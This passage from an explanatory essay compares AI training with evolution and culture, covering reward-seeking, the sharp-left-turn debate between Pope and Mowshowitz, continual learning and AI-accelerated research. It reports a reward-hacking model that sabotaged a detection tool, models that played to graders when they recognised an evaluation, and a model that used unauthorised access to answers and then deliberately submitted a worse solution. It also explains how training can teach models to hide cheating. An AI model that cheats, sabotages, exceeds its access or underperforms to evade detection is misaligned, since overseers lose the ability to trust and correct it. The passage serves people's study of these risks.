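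This assumes that reward-seeking learned on one type of task carries over completely to the others. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion using a mathematical toy model, where enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a more general framework for measuring the separate training pressures behind a trait's rise. It also predicts that more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, even when the amount of computation stays the same. The researchers, who also came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested the framework on several models and training methods.

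The layered picture explains this part of the evidence well. Natural selection favoured animals with a general liking for sweetness over those with a separate taste for every fruit, and saccharin exploits that general liking. Varied training may similarly favour a general interest in the grader, which misleads the model wherever the grader is wrong.

### From cheating at code to sabotage

Other evidence fits the picture less well. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on a model that learned to cheat at programming. They first gave a pretrained model documents describing several tricks, such as making a program quit early with a signal that falsely indicates success. They then trained it with rewards on real coding tasks they knew were open to such tricks.

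The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, its behaviour worsened on every other measure the researchers used, although they had never trained it to misbehave in those ways. When they asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it acted as an agent.

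Selection explains why the cheating spread, since cheating earned reward, but not the sabotage, which earned nothing. In another of the experiments, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated almost every time, yet its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. This suggests that the sabotage had a cause other than hitchhiking on the cheating.

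The actions and rewards were much the same with and without the permission, so the difference must come mainly from what cheating meant in each case. Pretraining text presumably connects forbidden cheating, but not permitted cheating, with dishonest people who do other bad things. This explanation depends on the cultural content of the training data. The saccharin example has no equivalent, because a rat that drinks saccharin doesn't become more aggressive or deceitful as a result.

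The same kind of spread can be beneficial. OpenAI rewarded models for good behaviour in realistic scenarios and found improvements on dozens of tests, including in areas the training hadn't covered. The improvements also persisted when people tried to undermine them.

### Can developers correct the inner test?

An obvious objection to comparing these failures with evolution's is that AI developers can examine a network's activations, repair a faulty grader and return to an earlier version of the model. Nobody inspected animals' brains while natural selection was shaping them, or adjusted their tastes when saccharin appeared. Developers can discover that the inner test is wrong before it causes a disaster, and even a change of wording can help, as the permission to cheat did.

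This is a good reason not to infer from human history that AI systems must end up pursuing the wrong things. But developers usually judge a correction by running tests, and those tests are stand-ins too. Højmark and colleagues found models that recognised they were being evaluated. One chose the users' preference, reasoning that graders would reward that choice. They also cite a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos got unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect one might look suspicious.

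Training against a detector can make this problem worse. Suppose a model cheats in 100 answers and a detector catches 90 of them. If training punishes those 90 and rewards the other ten, undetected cheating covaries positively with reward, so the model may learn to hide its cheating rather than cheat less. Developers can avoid that pressure by keeping some detectors out of training and using them only for inspection. A weaker pressure remains if they try several training runs and release whichever model passes those detectors, because that choice is itself a form of selection.

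## Do the gains of a fast layer survive into the next generation?

A developer who keeps the better of two trained models also keeps everything that model has learned. Natural selection can favour an animal that learns quickly, but its offspring inherit none of what it learned.

In the 1880s the German biologist August Weismann cut off the tails of five generations of mice, and all 901 of their young had normal tails. He argued that eggs and sperm come from a separate line of cells, which changes in the rest of the body don't affect. The same barrier applies to learning. When a rat learns a maze, connections between its neurons change, and biologists know of no process that could write those changes into the DNA of its eggs or sperm. Parents do pass on some chemical marks that affect how genes work, but there is no good evidence that these could carry anything as detailed as a route through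 a maze.

Learning can still influence genes indirectly, through the Baldwin effect. If animals survive a new poisonous berry only because they learn to avoid it, their survival gives selection time to act. It favours animals born with a dislike of the berry's taste, because they eat fewer berries before they learn. After many generations, the dislike can be inborn throughout the population, even though nothing any animal learned entered its genes.

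### How culture accumulates

Culture gets around the barrier because people can learn directly from each other rather than through their genes. As with the copied technique that grew by one step per generation, how much accumulates depends on how much is lost in transmission. If each generation discovers one new technique and passes on a fraction r of those it already had, the number levels off at 1 / (1 − r). A species that passes on nothing has one technique, one that passes on half has two, one that passes on 90% has ten, and one that passes on 99% has a hundred. The individuals are equally clever in all four cases, so a modest improvement in transmission can greatly increase the number of techniques without any change in the brain.

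What people know may also help them discover more. A small increase in the share of techniques passed on can then turn slow decline into lasting growth. Suppose each generation discovers 4% as many techniques as it already has. If it passes on 95% of its existing techniques, the stock shrinks by 1% per generation. If it passes on 97%, the stock grows by 1% and doubles about every 70 generations.

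Cultures do sometimes lose skills. In the 1820s an epidemic among the Inuit of north-west Greenland killed many of the older people who knew how to make kayaks and bows. The survivors had the same genes and still needed kayaks, but they went without them for about 40 years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them how to build kayaks.

### Writing results into the weights

AI training has no such barrier, because the weights that change during learning are the same ones a developer copies into the next version. If a model finds a proof after 50 attempts, training on that proof can make the next version more likely to find similar ones on the first attempt. AlphaZero trained its network on the results of its own search. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025) describes systems that do something similar in mathematics, using a program that checks proofs.

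This contrast matters for a prediction about AI. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Nate Soares warned of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields while its good behaviour doesn't keep up. His main precedent was human evolution. Natural selection, a slow outer loop, produced brains that learned much faster than it did, and human abilities then rose abruptly by evolutionary standards. If training produces a fast learner inside a network, the network's abilities might rise abruptly too.

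### Pope's reply

Quintin Pope rejected this inference in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), arguing that humanity's rise had a particular cause that AI training lacks.

He starts with the learning that animals lose when they die, which was almost all of it before culture. If a brain makes two small updates a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation, while natural selection makes one adjustment to the genes. If culture saves even one in 10,000 of those updates, it keeps more than 100,000 per generation, so it would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

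The figure is based on counting one update in a brain as equal to one generation of selection, and nobody knows how to compare the two. But even if the figure is a thousand times too high, culture would still be a hundred times faster.

On this account, people stopped losing most of what they learned, but their brains didn't suddenly become much better at learning. Pope thinks AI developers have already made the equivalent change, because they put most of their computing power into one long training run that keeps its gains, instead of millions of short runs that they throw away.

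New models often start from random weights again, which wastes earlier training. Pope answers that each leading model uses far more computing power than the last. If each uses ten times as much, all its predecessors together used only about 11% as much as the newest one (1/10 + 1/100 + …). Recovering all that earlier training would help a little but wouldn't produce a leap like the human one.

For the human pattern to repeat itself for the same reason, Pope says developers would have to:

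1. deliberately create an inner learner whose own training goal doesn't mention human values;
2. give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer loop gets;
3. let it run without supervision or correction from the outer loop.

He thinks this is a terrible plan even for someone who cares only about capability. As evidence, he points to a training method that used 10 to 40 times as much computation in its inner loop as in its outer one. Later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop.

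Pope thought very fast progress could happen if AIs did AI research or gathered their own training data, but he expected both to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture and easier to study in advance.

### What one precedent can show

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023) that Pope's conditions were far too strict. He thought an inner learner could be dangerous if it were better than the outer loop at the things that matter and hard enough for the outer loop to control, even if nobody created it on purpose and its advantage were smaller than billions to one.

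Pope replied that he had listed the conditions for a jump with the same cause as the human one, and that jumps with other causes were a separate matter. That is a fair defence, but it also limits how reassuring the list can be, since the list doesn't rule out jumps with other causes.

Mowshowitz also argued that Pope's two routes to fast progress closely resemble human culture. AIs that improve AI training are like people who find better ways to teach, and AIs that gather their own data are like people who prepare lessons for their children. Pope accepted some likeness in the second case but little in the first, partly because people have never been able to redesign their own brains. This difference isn't very comforting, since AI researchers can improve the AI itself as well as what it is taught.

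The two also disagreed about whether human history is evidence at all. By Bayes's rule,

new odds = old odds × P(human jump if such jumps are a general tendency) / P(human jump if they aren't)

Pope thinks that both probabilities are close to 1, because culture would have caused the human jump with or without a general tendency, so the odds stay the same. Mowshowitz argues that if civilisation had instead developed gradually over millions of years, a sudden jump in AI would surely have looked less likely, so the actual history must make it look somewhat more likely. Pope replies that such a gradual history was almost impossible, and that he would have had to rethink nearly everything if it had happened.

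How strongly the human jump supports a general tendency depends on how sure we are of Pope's explanation. Suppose someone gives a general tendency a 20% chance, is 80% sure that culture alone would have caused the jump, and thinks that otherwise only a general tendency could have caused it. The jump is then 1/0.8 times as likely with a general tendency as without one, so the chance of a general tendency rises only to 24%. If the person is only 20% sure of Pope's explanation, it rises to 56%. Mowshowitz is right that the precedent is some evidence for a general tendency, but the evidence is weak if Pope has correctly identified the cause.

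### Does anyone know why human abilities rose?

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, doubts that anyone understands the cause well enough. He points out that animals also pass on more than genes. Young animals copy their parents, mothers transmit hormones and microbes, and beavers leave dams for the next generation. Monkeys have many neurons that respond both to their own actions and to the same actions by others, which could help with copying. If passing on what was learned is very useful and many species can already do some of it, it would be odd for evolution to have left such a large gain unused.

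Animal copying is still compatible with Pope's explanation. In the simple model above, a species that passes on half of its techniques is only twice as well off as one that passes on none. The large gains come when transmission is already good, and human language may have made it good enough. Without language, most animal channels can carry very little general knowledge.

The timing is harder to explain. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. If a generation lasts 25 years, our species lived for more than 11,000 generations without farms. People could copy and teach throughout that time, so the ability to pass on learning can't by itself explain when the later rise came.

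Kulveit suggests that ancestral humans may already have been passing on as much as was useful, until a discovery such as fire or symbolic language made it worthwhile to learn more from others. Culture may also have become a search process of its own, in which ideas compete to spread through many brains at once. If progress depended on one particular discovery, steady trends beforehand might have given no warning. A threshold in the share of knowledge passed on would also fit the long delay, but archaeologists can't measure that share for people who lived 100,000 years ago.

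Pope's premise that we know the mechanism is therefore still disputed. Kulveit argues that we understand human evolution too poorly to rule out a jump in AI. He doesn't conclude that one will happen, and he is also sceptical of strong conclusions that others have drawn from that history.

### Learning that ends with the conversation

Pope's other main premise, that AI already keeps its gains, is only partly true. A model keeps what it learns in training, but *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026) points out that no process transfers what it learns in context to its weights.

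A model in use resembles one of Pope's animals before culture in that its many copies learn things every day and lose them. If developers found a reliable way to gather that learning into the weights, they could set off the kind of rise Pope described, for much the same reason.

Less is probably lost than the number of conversations suggests. Thousands of copies of a model may learn the same fact about a piece of software, and much of the rest, such as the names of one person's files, is useless to anyone else. Agents can also save some of what they learn in skill files and shared records, and developers can train on successful work. These partial remedies make gradual improvement more likely than a sudden jump.

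Researchers disagree about how hard it will be to achieve continual learning, which is learning that goes on after training ends. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026), Patel and Sutskever consider the lack of it a serious obstacle. Amodei said there was some evidence that the problem is easier than it seems, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfactory solution in 2026.

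*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (July 2026) called the question undecided. Its experiments trained small Qwen models on invented facts, one after another. A model trained on a single bare statement could often recite the fact but not use it. For example, it might repeat that a bridge opened in 1931 but fail to say whether the bridge is older than one from 1950. Training on many different restatements reduced the gap between reciting and using from 27.4 to 5.4 percentage points. That solves part of the problem, but a learner also has to keep old facts while it adds new ones.

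Saving more in the context may not fully replace updating the weights. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Byrnes argues that a network with fixed weights can't reproduce what a learner does as its weights change over millions of steps. If he is right, a model can't learn to learn continually just by imitating records of people who do. But long contexts and good notes might still be enough for a lot of useful work.

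### Is long reasoning the missing inner loop?

In a discussion of *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, a reader asked whether long written reasoning now nearly meets Pope's three conditions. A model can try several approaches to a hard problem and learn from the ones that fail before training changes its weights.

The ratio of inner steps to updates is still far below the billion to one that Pope had in mind. If a model writes 100,000 tokens before an update, and each token counts as one inner step, the ratio is 100,000 to 1, which is ten thousand times smaller. The model also starts with a lot of information about human values from its pretraining text.

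A more important difference, raised in the reply in the same discussion, is that training can make the individual steps of a successful piece of reasoning more likely, whereas natural selection could never act on what an animal had thought or seen. So the weights keep part of what the inner loop achieved, and lost learning doesn't build up over a long period. Long reasoning therefore doesn't recreate the cause that Pope identified.

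It does bear on his third condition, supervision. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* (2025) uses "slack" for how far an inner learner can go before the outer process corrects it. A model has more slack if the grader checks only the final answer, and still more if it reasons in its activations, where people can't read the steps.

Byrnes makes a similar point with an imaginary designer, Ev, who builds humans 100,000 years ago, gives them a liking for sweetness and a dislike of pain, tests them in Africa and then leaves. When she returns today, people still like sweet things, but they have invented ice cream, birth control and video games, and many of them do things she never expected. Her tests were sound for the world where she ran them, but people then used their growing knowledge to change that world. The implications for AI depend on how closely people supervise systems that keep discovering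 new options. Developers can watch far more closely than Ev did, but they may not keep doing so if the systems work much faster than people can follow.

### When AI does the research

AI research by AIs, one of the two routes to fast progress that Pope left open, is already well under way. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also found that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. But outsiders can't easily check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic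 in October 2026*, 2026).

Other figures suggest larger gains, but they don't measure research progress directly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a survey described in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, the median employee estimated that AI had raised their output fourfold, which Anthropic thinks is a little high.

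Output can grow much faster than progress. If half of a project's time goes to writing code and half to waiting for experiments, making the coding eight times faster shortens the project by less than half, because the wait stays the same.

AI can also take over whole projects. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, nine agents worked on an open-ended safety problem for a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000. They closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. If the researchers each worked 40 hours, they achieved more per hour than the agents, but the agents could all work at once and cost about $22 an hour.

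So far this looks like rapid acceleration rather than a sudden break. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI needs for such research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months in METR's original measurements, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. A doubling of research speed is also tiny compared with the factor of 100,000 that Pope estimated for human culture.

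But each gain in research speed can make the next one come sooner. Suppose every advance doubles the speed of research, and the first takes 12 months. If all the advances are equally difficult, the second takes six months, the third takes three, and the infinite series takes two years in total. If each advance is twice as difficult as the last, every one takes 12 months and progress never speeds up. In Mowshowitz's summary, METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, but nobody knows whether that will continue.

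### Ideas without a checker

Byrnes thinks Pope's account of human progress omits an important step. Besides passing ideas on, people have to pick out the good ones and keep building on them. Mathematicians did this for centuries without proof-checking software, relying on a sense of plausibility that improved with practice. Byrnes wrote in January 2025 that public AI models couldn't yet keep selecting good ideas and building on them.

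Pope agrees that a model can improve on its own only if it can tell its good answers from its bad ones. If 10% of a model's answers are right, and its judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones, half of the accepted answers are right. If the next version reproduces that mix of right and wrong answers, 90% of the answers the judge accepts from it will be right.

A consistent flaw in the judge eventually spoils self-improvement. Suppose the judge always accepts one kind of wrong answer, which starts out a tenth as common as right answers. Its ratio to right answers grows by about 11% each round, so the two are equally common after 22 rounds. Proof checkers and the rules of chess have no such flaw, so self-improvement can go much further in formal proof and chess than in business or philosophy.

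Recent evidence suggests that this difference still matters. Newsroom America reports that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Researchers disagree about whether training on work that programs can check will gradually improve judgement, or whether better judgement will need a new method of learning, which could make the improvement more abrupt.
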